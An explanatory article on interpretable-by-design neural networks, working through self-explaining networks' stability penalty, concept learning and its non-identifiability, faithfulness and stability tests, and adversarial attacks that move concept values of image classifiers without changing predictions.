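# Self-explaining networks, neural additive models, concept whitening and disentanglement: neural networks built to be interpretable

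## What is an interpretable-by-design neural network?

An interpretable-by-design neural network is a neural network whose structure explains its predictions. To find out why it gave a loan applicant a low score, someone looks at quantities the network computed to produce that score. The alternative is to use a second program to analyse the network after training. Researchers also call such models "self-interpretable", "inherently interpretable" or "ante-hoc". Four designs of this kind are self-explaining neural networks, neural additive models, concept whitening, and training objectives intended to give each factor behind the data its own coordinate. The first two are explicit attempts to recover the interpretability of a linear model.

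### A model that a person can read

Take an invented model of house prices, in thousands of dollars, with three features:

price = 50 + 2 × floor area (m²) + 15 × bedrooms − 3 × distance to the station (km)

For a house of 80 square metres with two bedrooms, five kilometres out, the model gives 50 + 160 + 30 − 15 = 225. The terms of the sum explain the result, since floor area adds 160, the bedrooms add 30, and distance subtracts 15. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) attributes this readability to three properties. The inputs are measured quantities, each weight shows how far and in which direction its feature moves the output, and the contributions add up without interfering with one another.

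Each property can fail, even in a linear model. If the inputs are the pixels of a photograph, a person can't interpret the weight on any single pixel. Size can also make a linear model hard to read. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, cite the researcher Zachary Lipton's remark that a linear model with very many features is no more readable than a compact neural network.

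The weights themselves can also mislead, and this problem is easier to miss. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that coefficients stop being a good guide to a feature's contribution once features correlate. Suppose every house in the data has exactly one bedroom per 40 square metres. Then this second model gives the same price as the first for every one of those houses:

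price = 50 + 3 × floor area − 25 × bedrooms − 3 × distance

Both models predict 225 for the example house, but a bedroom adds 15,000 dollars in the first and takes off 25,000 in the second. These weights lack what statisticians call *identifiability*, which a model has when the data determine its parts uniquely, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling.

Both formulas are perfectly *faithful*, even though at least one of them must be wrong about houses. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually drives the model's output, and each formula is the exact calculation that produces its output.

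### What a deep network loses

A deep network is a stack of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Each output is an activation. The latent space of a layer is the space of all the activation vectors it can produce, and an axis is one coordinate direction in that space, usually the output of a single unit. In a classifier, the last layer produces a logit for each class, a raw score that a fixed formula turns into a probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the right answers.

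In an ordinary fully connected network that takes the three house features as input, every unit in the first layer combines floor area with bedrooms and distance. The next layer then combines the outputs of those units. After a few layers, no single number in the network is the contribution of floor area, and the effect of one more square metre depends on everything else about the house. This mixing also gives the network much of its power, since real prices depend on combinations of features.

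Individual pixels in an image have no meaning on their own, so people look for meaning in the network's hidden layers instead. The usual unit of explanation there is a *concept*, a property a person can name, such as "striped" or "has a wing". Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) point out in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* that some units of an ordinary trained network line up with a concept, but other information about the same concept may be scattered over the rest of the layer. An ordinary training loss does not reward keeping that information in one place.

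### Explaining afterwards, and the case against it

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. LIME, a common one, perturbs a single input and fits a small linear model to the outputs for nearby inputs. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a rule from cooperative game theory. A saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered most to the prediction. *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes that such methods have the advantage of leaving the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

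The best-known criticism of post hoc explanation comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. It must therefore differ somewhere, and the user does not know where. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, which makes it a poor basis for a parole decision.

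Even an explanation that closely matches a model's predictions may not reflect how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the available data, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Saliency maps have a different problem, which is that maps of the evidence for different classes can look essentially the same. Rudin shows an image where this happens for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

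An imperfect explanation may still be good enough, and one can measure how good, so the argument that post hoc explanations "must be wrong" proves less than it seems to. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, add up the feature effects in an explanation, fit only an overall level, and score the sum by how well it reproduces the model's predictions on unseen data. They tested 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs. Partial dependence curves (the average prediction as one feature varies) scored slightly better than SHAP where features were independent, while SHAP scored better on real data with dependent features. The test gives post hoc explanations a standard to meet, but it does not answer the COMPAS objection, because an explanation can predict a model's output well from the wrong features.

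Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Her evidence includes a list of three if-then rules, using age, sex and prior offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She also cites a 2018 credit-scoring competition in which interpretable models performed as well as black boxes. She explains such results with the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models that come close to the best achievable accuracy on a dataset. She argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable model, though she presents this as plausible rather than proven.

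A drawback of a large Rashomon set is that its models can contradict each other, as the two house-price formulas do about bedrooms. Rudin regards such instability as an advantage because a domain expert can choose the version that makes most sense. That is reasonable if the goal is only prediction, but it does not much help a reader who takes the weights as a discovery about the housing market.

### What interpretability may cost

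Rudin concedes that the choice of algorithm matters for raw pixels and sound. On tabular data, the evidence is mixed. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, compared their interpretable network with an unrestricted deep network. In predicting hospital mortality, the interpretable network scored 0.830 and the unrestricted one 0.832, on a measure where 1 is perfect. In predicting California house prices, the interpretable network's error was about 14% higher, at 0.562 against 0.492. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque ensembles beat decision trees and decision lists by a limited margin.

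Some interpretable models also take longer to train than others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those optimised for sparse structure were significantly slower to train. The study compared interpretable models only with one another, so its results do not measure the gap to a black box. The trade-off seems to hold in some cases and not in others, so anyone with a particular dataset has to measure it.

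A second reply to Rudin, separate from accuracy, is that a readable structure can be built from unreadable parts. Agarwal and colleagues concede in a footnote that linear models, shallow trees and additive models are interpretable only if their features are. Even with interpretable features, the model may be too intricate to use. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that additive models, though regarded as "glass-box", often learn functions too irregular for a practitioner to check against domain knowledge.

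### Four designs and what each promises

A **self-explaining neural network** keeps the weighted sum of a linear model but recomputes the weights for every input. A sub-network called the coefficient function outputs one weight per concept, and the prediction combines the weighted concepts. The network is designed so that the weights behave like those of an ordinary linear model near any given input, and so that similar inputs receive similar explanations, which is called *stability*. Researchers can test stability by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the weights change. They can test faithfulness by removing a concept and comparing the change in the output with that concept's contribution in the explanation.

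A **neural additive model** is a generalized additive model, meaning that it sums one function per feature and passes the sum through a link function, such as the one that turns a score into a probability. Each function is a small neural network that receives a single feature and can be plotted as a curve, called the *shape function*. Agarwal and colleagues claim that these plots describe exactly how the model computes a prediction. Readers can test this by reading the contributions off the curves and adding them up. It is a separate and harder test to check whether a second training run yields the same curves.

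**Concept whitening** constrains one hidden layer of an image classifier without changing the form of the prediction. It removes the correlations between the layer's activations, then rotates the latent space so that each chosen concept lies along its own axis. If this works, pictures of airplanes score high on the airplane axis, other pictures do not, and the classifier is about as accurate as before. Chen and colleagues say the module gives some insight into what a network is doing, but not a full understanding of its computations.

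**Disentanglement objectives** usually start without any named concepts. The standard example is the β-VAE, a network that compresses each input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it, with a penalty on the statistics of the code. A *factor of variation* is a quantity that generates the data, such as an object's position or colour. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) uses a definition in which a disentangled representation has single units that respond to changes in single factors and are relatively unaffected by changes in the others. Researchers can check this only when they know the true factors, as with computer-drawn images. Even then, they do not agree on how to measure disentanglement, according to *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024).

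*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts self-interpretable networks into five families by the kind of explanation they give. Self-explaining networks and neural additive models belong to the attribution family, which assigns each feature a share of the output, and concept whitening belongs to the concept family. Prototype networks compare parts of an input with learned examples; for example, they classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head resembles a sparrow's head from the training set. The other two families build logical rules or explicit mathematical functions into the network. The survey has no separate family for disentanglement, but Marcinkevičs and Vogt place the β-VAE, a disentanglement model, under interpretable representation learning.

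### Guarantee and encouragement

A designer can impose a property on a network through its architecture or through a penalty in the training loss, and much confusion about these models comes from conflating the two. The architecture of a neural additive model has no connections between the sub-networks of different features, so the model is additive whatever weights it learns. With a penalty, training trades the property off against accuracy. The property then holds only approximately, to a degree that depends on the strength of the penalty, and is not guaranteed for inputs unlike the training data.

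The house example shows how little an architecture can guarantee by itself. Suppose the three weights depend on the input, as in a self-explaining network, and there is no constant. The network could then set the weight on floor area to the predicted price divided by the floor area, and the other two weights to zero. For the house above, this gives 2.8125 × 80 = 225. The prediction is an exact weighted sum with one nonzero term, but an arbitrary deep network computes the weight. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that without further constraints their model would be no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore add a penalty on unstable weights, which encourages interpretability but does not guarantee it.

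| Design | Holds by construction | Depends on training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining network | The output combines separate weighted concepts | Stable weights; concepts a person can recognise |
| Neural additive model | Each contribution depends on one feature only | Curves simple enough to read |
| Concept whitening | Activations with zero mean, unit variance and no correlation, up to numerical approximation | Each concept's examples score highest on its own axis |
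| β-VAE | A code of fixed length | One factor per coordinate |

The middle column leaves out identifiability. Agarwal and colleagues shift every curve to an average of zero, which prevents constants from moving between curves, but when floor area and number of bedrooms are correlated, the effect of one can still be attributed to the other. The problem is worse for disentanglement. Marcinkevičs and Vogt report a theoretical result that learning disentangled representations without supervision is impossible unless the designer builds in assumptions about the data or the model.

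Ji and colleagues note that many self-interpretable networks also keep less transparent components to stay expressive, such as the encoder that turns raw inputs into concepts. A self-explaining network shows its user the weight on each concept, but the coefficient function that produces the weights is still a deep network. To find out why it produced a particular weight, the user still needs post hoc methods.

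## How does a self-explaining neural network compute and stabilise its explanation?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola build their network from a linear regression in three steps, noting at each step what must hold for the weights to stay interpretable.

The first step lets the weights depend on the input. In the invented house-price model, an extra bedroom adds 15,000 dollars to every house. In a real city it might add 30,000 near the station and 5,000 in a distant suburb. With weights that vary, the model becomes

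f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ

where the coefficient function computes θ(x). Statisticians already had models of this kind. Marcinkevičs and Vogt trace the idea to the varying-coefficient models of Hastie and Tibshirani, in which each weight changes smoothly with some chosen variable, such as time. In a self-explaining network the inputs themselves change the weights, and a deep network takes the place of the smooth curve. The cost is that an explanation now holds only locally, because each house has its own list of weights.

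The second step, meant for inputs such as images, replaces the raw features with k concepts, h₁(x) to hₖ(x). Each is a single number, the degree to which the concept is present. A designer can write the concepts by hand, for example as image filters or distances to stored examples, or have another network learn them. Setting h(x) = x brings back the raw features, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do for tabular data. The coefficient function receives the raw input x, whatever the concepts are.

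The third step replaces the sum with a more general aggregator g:

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

The explanation of a prediction is the list of concept values and their weights. A classifier has one weight per concept for each class, and the user normally looks at the weights for the predicted class.

### The five conditions

A model of this form counts as self-explaining only if it meets five conditions.

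1. The aggregator is monotone and additively separable, which means that one can write it as a sum of functions of one term each. No term can change the effect of another.
2. Raising a term θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) never lowers the output, so a positive contribution always counts in favour of the prediction.
3. Near any input x₀, the weights change by at most some multiple L of the change in the concepts: ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ for every x within some distance δ of x₀.
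4. Each concept is an interpretable representation of the input.
5. The number of concepts is small.

The choice of g determines whether the first two conditions hold, and a plain sum, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use in all their experiments, satisfies both. The designer chooses k. There is no formula for the fourth condition, which depends on the application and on who reads the explanation.

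The third condition formalises stability, but it is weaker than it looks. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let L and δ differ from input to input, since a single bound for the whole input space might be too strict for irregular data. But when h(x) = x, practically any standard network satisfies the condition for some L, because its outputs can't change infinitely fast, so the size of L is what matters. The condition is stricter with learned concepts, since two neighbouring inputs with identical concept values must then receive identical weights, which the architecture does not enforce.

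### Why free weights explain nothing

Unconstrained weights can all collapse onto one feature, as they did onto floor area in the house example. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, give a case in which the right weights are known. Suppose the true relationship is y = x₁ + 3x₂. At the point (2, 4) the answer is 2 + 12 = 14, and the weights a reader would want are (1, 3). A network could instead output

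θ₁(x) = (x₁ + 3x₂)/x₁ and θ₂(x) = 0

At (2, 4) this gives the weights (7, 0), and 7 × 2 + 0 × 4 is also 14. The second network predicts correctly wherever x₁ is not zero, so more test data would not reveal a problem. Yet its explanation gives x₂ no influence, even though x₂ contributes 12 of the 14. At each input the training data fix only one number, the prediction, but the network has two weights it can adjust to produce that number, and would have twenty if there were twenty features.

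Training alone does not always avoid such solutions. In *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data*, Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023) present a network that generates linear weights for each input, and they state that it "intrinsically" learns similar linear models for neighbouring inputs. Hammer and colleagues trained that design on data from y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise. Its test error was 0.0115, close to the unavoidable 0.01 due to noise. At an arbitrarily chosen test point, the true local effects of the two features were 0.667 and 0.905, but the network's weights were −0.005 and 0.009. The intercept accounted for nearly all of the prediction, so a user would have concluded that neither feature mattered.

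The design of Kadra and colleagues penalises the sum of the absolute weights, a standard way to get short explanations. Hammer and colleagues argue that this penalty makes the collapse worse, and the arithmetic supports this. The penalty for a given output is smallest when all the weight is on the largest input. At (2, 4), the weights (0, 3.5) give the same output as the correct weights, 14, but their absolute values sum to 3.5 instead of 4. At the test point in the experiment, both features were smaller than 1 in absolute value, so the penalty was smallest with all the weight on the intercept, which multiplies a constant 1.

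The same failure occurs with images. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) trained several networks that multiply each pixel by a computed weight and add up the results. They used synthetic pictures of shapes, for which they knew the relevant pixels. A version with a crude final stage for producing the weights classified the pictures accurately, but its weights identified the relevant pixels hardly better than chance.

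### Deriving the stability penalty

Suppose for a moment that the weights were constants and g a sum. Then f would be a linear function of the concepts z = h(x), and its derivative with respect to each concept would be that concept's weight. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want their network to behave this way in the neighbourhood of any input, so that ∇_z f, the derivative of the output with respect to the concepts, stays close to θ(x). They consider this hard to enforce directly and go through the inputs instead. By the chain rule,

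∇ₓf = ∇_z f · Jₕ(x)

where Jₕ(x), the Jacobian of h, is the table of derivatives of every concept with respect to every input. Putting θ(x) in the place of ∇_z f gives an equation that ought to hold approximately, and the penalty is the size of the mismatch:

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Standard software can compute every part of this expression by automatic differentiation. When the concepts are the raw features, the Jacobian is the identity matrix and the penalty compares the weights with the gradient of the output. For the two networks above, the penalty at the point (2, 4) is as follows.

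| | Weights (1, 3) | Weights (7, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 14 | 14 |
| Gradient of the output | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Gradient minus weights | (0, 0) | (−6, 3) |
| Penalty | 0 | √45 ≈ 6.7 |

The gradients agree because the two networks compute the same function. When x₁ increases from 2 to 2.1, the output rises to 14.1, but someone who read the weight of 7 as the slope would expect 14.7.

The extra 0.6 disappears because the weight drops from 7 to about 6.71 as x₁ rises. In general, when g is a sum, a small change in the input affects the output by changing both the concepts and the weights. The term θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x) is the effect through the concepts, so the penalty measures the effect through the weights. The blog post *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* explains that the penalty is high when the derivative of the whole network differs greatly from the derivative of the same network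 with its weights frozen.

The penalty makes the weights match the function's local slope, so a low penalty does not guarantee stable weights where the slope changes abruptly. For example, a model with one feature can compute f(x) = |x| with a weight of +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. The weight equals the derivative everywhere except at zero, where there is no derivative, so the penalty is zero. Yet the inputs 0.001 and −0.001 receive opposite explanations. Both are correct, because the slope changes from −1 to +1 at zero.

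Hammer and colleagues raise two practical objections to this penalty. Training with it means differentiating a derivative, which takes a lot of memory and time when there are many features. The exact gradient of a flexible network can also fluctuate from point to point, so that the weights fit noise. Instead of using the gradient, they check whether the weights at one point predict the network's output at nearby points. In the experiment where the weights had collapsed, this brought them to 0.656 and 0.913, close to the true effects, while the test error hardly changed, at 0.0118.

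### Learning the concepts

The method could stop here for tabular data, but images require a separate set of concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would ideally take these from experts, such as a doctor who looks for irregular or elongated tissue in a scan. When no expert list exists, they train the network to learn the concepts along with everything else. The learned concepts should preserve the relevant information in the input, overlap little, and mean something to a person.

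To preserve information, h is trained as the first half of an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses the input and a decoder network rebuilds it. If the decoder can rebuild the image from the concept values, those values must contain most of what was in the image. Training also encourages sparsity, so that only a few concepts are active for any one input, to limit overlap between concepts. The training loss has no term for what the concepts mean. After training, the reader interprets each concept by working out what the few examples that activate it most strongly have in common.

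The full training loss has three terms:

L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂)

The training loss has three terms. The first is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the stability penalty, whose weight λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for stability. The third, with weight ξ, compares the input x with its reconstruction x̂ and also encourages sparsity. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a public reimplementation, gives sparsity a separate weight of 0.00002, compared with 1 for reconstruction. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) uses all three terms, and *CoxSE* (2026) applies self-explaining networks to survival analysis.

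Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola limit the network to five concepts on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One concept responds mostly to diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens, and it counts strongly in favour of the predicted class for both of the digits they display. Another, whose top examples are mainly stylised twos, supports one prediction and counts against the other. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the concepts are dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. When the network misclassifies a deer as a ship, the explanation suggests that the blue background caused the error, and it also shows that the network had no concept closer to "ship" than "blue".

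An autoencoder is an odd choice for this job because it keeps whatever helps to rebuild the image, such as the slant of the handwriting, even if that has no bearing on which digit was written. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* makes this criticism and adds that an autoencoder does not guarantee that its coordinates capture separate properties. The post proposes an autoencoder with a probabilistic code instead.

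Lobet and Chiaromonte question whether a self-explaining network with learned concepts adds anything. The last layer of an ordinary classifier already forms a weighted sum of learned features, with fixed weights. A self-explaining network keeps the opaque features and makes the weights opaque too, so the user faces two black boxes instead of one. They propose that the user specify the features and a deep network learn only the weights. The objection seems right for images, where the whole explanation depends on how a reader interprets a few example pictures. It doesn't apply to tabular data, where features such as age or number of prior offences need no interpreting. The stability penalty doesn't keep the concepts stable either. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, altered images so that the concept values changed drastically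 while the weights stayed much the same.

### The faithfulness test

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set the feature weights to zero one at a time, recorded how much the probability of the predicted class dropped each time, and computed the correlation between these drops and the weights. They ran this test on small tabular datasets, where they also tested LIME and SHAP, and on MNIST with learned concepts.

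Removal is cleaner here than in an ordinary image network, where an experimenter has to paint pixels black or grey and hope that the network treats them as missing. But the test is easy to pass. Setting a weight to zero deletes exactly one term from a sum, so a large drop for a large term is mostly arithmetic. Even the degenerate weights (7, 0) do well, because removing the first weight takes the output from 14 to 0 and removing the second leaves it at 14, as the explanation implies. A good score therefore confirms that the weights describe the final sum, but not that they describe how the output depends on the inputs.

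### Measuring stability

The stability test looks for the worst case. Around an input x₀ it searches for the neighbour whose explanation differs most, relative to how far away the neighbour is:

L̂(x₀) = the largest value of ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ for x within distance ε of x₀

This is an estimate of the L in the third condition, called a local Lipschitz estimate. It is 0 for the network with constant weights (1, 3). For the degenerate network it is about 3.4 in a very small neighbourhood of (2, 4), so a step of 0.1 in the worst direction changes the weight by about 0.34. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, the search runs over pairs of similar test examples.

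The measure can also be applied to post hoc methods by replacing θ with their feature scores and h with the raw input. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) did this for LIME, SHAP and five methods based on gradients or on masking parts of the input. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. In the most striking case, an almost invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the classifier's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but completely changed the saliency map. Methods that only query the model, especially LIME, were less stable than those that use its gradients.

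Self-explaining networks did much better on every dataset compared. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's conference poster gives figures for one handwritten seven with a little noise added: 6.23 for LIME, 1.45 for saliency maps, 0.91 for integrated gradients (a method that averages gradients along a path to the input), and 0.01 for the self-explaining network. If anything, the search procedure put their own model at a disadvantage, because they could follow its gradients to find the worst neighbour, whereas for the post hoc methods they had to search without gradients, using at most 200 evaluations, or 40 for LIME.

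The size of the gap on images is hard to interpret because the denominator measures distance between concept values for the self-explaining network and between pixels for the other methods, so 0.01 and 1.45 are not on the same scale. The tabular comparisons don't have this problem because their concepts are the raw features. A low score also doesn't prove that an explanation is good, since a method that gave the same explanation for every input would score zero. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal, and ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, for example when a classifier responds to background noise in a picture. Someone debugging the classifier would want the explanation to show the noise, but someone studying the animals in the pictures would not.

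Without the penalty, the self-explaining network's explanations varied widely, and sometimes contradicted each other, when the same digit was changed slightly. For two COMPAS defendants whose records differed only in whether the person was African American, the network trained with the penalty explained its predictions more consistently than the one trained without it.

### What stability cost in accuracy

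On MNIST, the network reached 99.11% test accuracy with no penalty (λ = 0) and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested (λ = 1). The network used for the published digit explanations scored 99.03%. On some datasets a moderate penalty raised accuracy, probably because it discouraged overfitting.

On COMPAS, the self-explaining network scored 82.02% and logistic regression scored 78.54%, after Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had removed examples whose label disagreed with at least 80% of otherwise identical examples. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 78.56%, which they judged to be on a par with other regularised models of its size. The models were small even for 2018, and the one for tabular data had hidden layers of ten, five and five units. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola left larger image collections, speech and language to future work.

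The reimplementation reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS, close to the published figures. Enforcing stable explanations lowered its accuracy by more than Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had reported.

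## How reliable are self-explaining networks, and do they work at scale?

The stability penalty stabilizes the weights of a self-explaining network but not its concept values, which can differ widely between two nearly identical inputs as long as the differences cancel in the weighted sum. The usual stability score doesn't detect this because it divides by the change in concept values, so larger changes make the network look more stable.

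### Moving the concepts without moving the prediction

Zheng and colleagues exploited this gap. They trained a network with 12 concepts on MNIST, using Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's code. For each test image, they searched for a small alteration that would bring its concept values close to those of a different digit. The search also discouraged changes in the predicted digit. Each pixel could change by at most 0.3, a common limit for attacks on MNIST, where pixel values usually run from 0 to 1.

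In the example shown, an altered nine still looks like a nine and the network still classifies it as a nine, but its concept values are close to those of a two. Across the test set, the distance in concept values between an altered image and an image of another digit was typically smaller than the distance between an unaltered image and its nearest neighbour of the same digit. If anything, the comparison put the attack at a disadvantage, because it could choose among only 100 random targets, while the search for natural neighbours covered the whole test set.

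The weights hardly changed, although Zheng and colleagues had expected them to resemble the weights for a two. This is a problem for the design because, if the concept values resemble those of a two and the weighted sum is still highest for nine, much of the evidence for nine must come from the weights, which are produced by a deep network that nobody can interpret.

Perfectly stable weights don't protect a network's explanations from attack. Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, a network that measures how far an image is from 15 learned example digits and combines the distances using fixed weights. Because the weights are fixed, its stability score is zero everywhere, the best possible. Before the attack, one image of a two was 0.23 from a learned example of a two. After the attack, that distance was 1.29 and the nearest example was a zero, at 0.94, although the network still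 classified the image as a two.

Zheng and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is adversarial training, in which the concept encoder trains on attacked images. The other is to limit how fast the concepts can change with the input. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) sets out the arithmetic behind such a limit. If the concepts never change by more than L times the change in the input, an attacker who wants to move them by 5 must change the input by at least 5/L, which is 0.5 when L = 10.

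Sarkar, Gupta and Iyengar (2019), in *Enforcing Linearity in DNN succours Robustness and Adversarial Image Generation*, combined both ideas in a classifier of the same form. They trained it on attacked images and penalised any difference in concepts or weights between an image and its attacked version. They report success in classification accuracy under attack, which shows that the predicted class holds up but doesn't show that the concepts do. They also found that the readable final sum helps an attacker. Because the output is a weighted sum of the concepts, a short formula gives the smallest concept change that should move an image into another class, and a search then finds an image with those concepts. The network classified an airplane as a bird and a horse as a deer when given images made this way.

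The closest test of adversarial training for concepts used concept bottleneck models, which learn their concepts from human labels. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) altered images to remove a concept from the model's output, add a false one, or do both, without changing the predicted class. In a knee scan, for example, the reported level of bone spurs could rise sharply with no change in the predicted severity of the disease. Adversarial training made the concepts harder to manipulate. Concepts were also more vulnerable when the model learned them together with the final task, as a self-explaining network does, than when it learned them beforehand. There is little direct evidence that either adversarial training or learning concepts beforehand protects the concepts of a self-explaining network.

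### What the training loss leaves open

Even without an attacker, training does not settle what the concepts are. Take a trained network with concepts h(x) and weights θ(x), choose any invertible matrix A of constants, and replace them with

h′(x) = A h(x) and θ′(x) = (A⁻¹)ᵀ θ(x)

The prediction is unchanged, because θ′ᵀh′ = θᵀA⁻¹A h = θᵀh. The stability penalty is also unchanged, because the Jacobian of the new concepts is A Jₕ, so θ′ᵀJₕ′ = θᵀA⁻¹A Jₕ = θᵀJₕ.

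Suppose an image scores 2 for "loop" and 1 for "vertical stroke", with weights of 3 and 1. The output is 6 + 1 = 7. Now replace the loop concept with "loop plus stroke" and keep the stroke concept. The values become 3 and 1, and weights of 3 and −2 give the same output, 9 − 2 = 7. The stroke concept has a value of 1 in both explanations, but it counts in favour of the prediction in the first and against it in the second.

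A network can usually make this switch by absorbing the matrices into the last linear layers of its two sub-networks. The penalty rules out most mixing that varies from input to input, because the derivatives of A would then enter the Jacobian. For constant mixing, only the reconstruction and sparsity terms can favor one alternative over another. The reconstruction term has very little effect on the choice, since the decoder can first multiply by A⁻¹ and then carry on as before.

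Sparsity favours some mixtures over others, but a network can also reduce the sparsity penalty by shrinking all the concept values. If they become a tenth as large and the weights and decoder scale up to match, a penalty on their size falls by nine-tenths and the prediction is unchanged. The same rescaling makes the stability score 100 times worse, so for learned concepts that score depends partly on an arbitrary scale. Networks that use raw features as concepts avoid these problems because the designer has fixed h.

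In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) trained a self-explaining network on MNIST and compared the five concepts it learned with four human ones: loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature. For each human concept, they measured how close each image lay in the network's latent space to examples with the concept, relative to examples without it. They then correlated these measurements with the network's weights.

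| Learned concept | Loop | Vertical line | Horizontal line | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.28 | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| 3 | −0.47 | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.00 | −0.63 | 0.07 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar match concepts 2, 3 and 5 to vertical lines, horizontal lines and loops, and find no good match for the other two. The matches they do find are loose. Concept 5 correlates more strongly with the absence of a horizontal line than with the presence of a loop. Concept 2 could stand for either a vertical line or a lack of curvature, and the test can't distinguish them because the labels mark 1, 4 and 7 as having a vertical line and all the other digits as having curvature. The correlations also use the weights, so they show when a concept matters to the prediction, not when it is present in the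 image.

### Repairing the concepts

Self-explaining networks are also harder to run on larger images, because the original penalty needs the derivative of every concept with respect to every pixel and the decoder adds many parameters. *C-SENN* (Sawada and Namamura, 2022) reports that the original network could not run on BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes labelled with the possible actions (forward, stop, left, right). An earlier modification could run on it because it replaced the decoder with a small discriminator and computed the penalty from an object detector's features instead of from pixels, but its concepts were hard to interpret.

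C-SENN replaces the discriminator with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar inputs similar representations. One loss term pulls together the concept values of scenes with the same label. Another compares each scene with a copy in which white noise covers everything except the detected objects. This term encourages each concept's values to agree across the two versions and not to correlate with those of other concepts. C-SENN's average F1 score over the four actions was 0.618 out of 1, compared with 0.539 for the earlier modification and 0.610 for a concept bottleneck model trained with human concept labels.

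The 21 concepts overlapped little with one another, but they also correlated weakly with the 21 human labels, such as "green light". Sawada and Nakamura suggest that such concepts could yield new insights, for example that the right-hand side of objects is a useful cue for turning right. The concepts could equally be arbitrary mixtures. The term that groups scenes by label depends only on dot products between scenes' concept values, which a rotation of the latent space preserves. Uncorrelated concepts with equal spread also stay uncorrelated after a rotation. Contrastive training therefore rules out some choices of A but still leaves more than one possible.

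Another fault is that images of the same class may not share concepts. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, measured how much the concept sets of two such images overlap, where 1 means identical sets. For the original self-explaining network, the average overlap was 0.61 to 0.81 on three digit datasets, but 0.21 to 0.31 on larger datasets of object pictures. This is some of the clearest evidence that the concepts get worse as the data get harder.

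Their own architecture reached 0.89 to 0.94 on digits and 0.47 to 0.71 on objects. It learns to give distorted copies of an image the same concepts, and it pulls the concepts of each class towards a shared average taken from different kinds of picture, such as photographs and sketches. Some of the gain is expected because the training loss directly rewards similar concepts within a class. The concepts also carried over better to new data. Accuracy on another collection of handwritten digits was 60%, compared with 43% for the original design, after training on plentiful data from MNIST and little from the target set. On photographs of house numbers, it was only 23%, compared with 11%.

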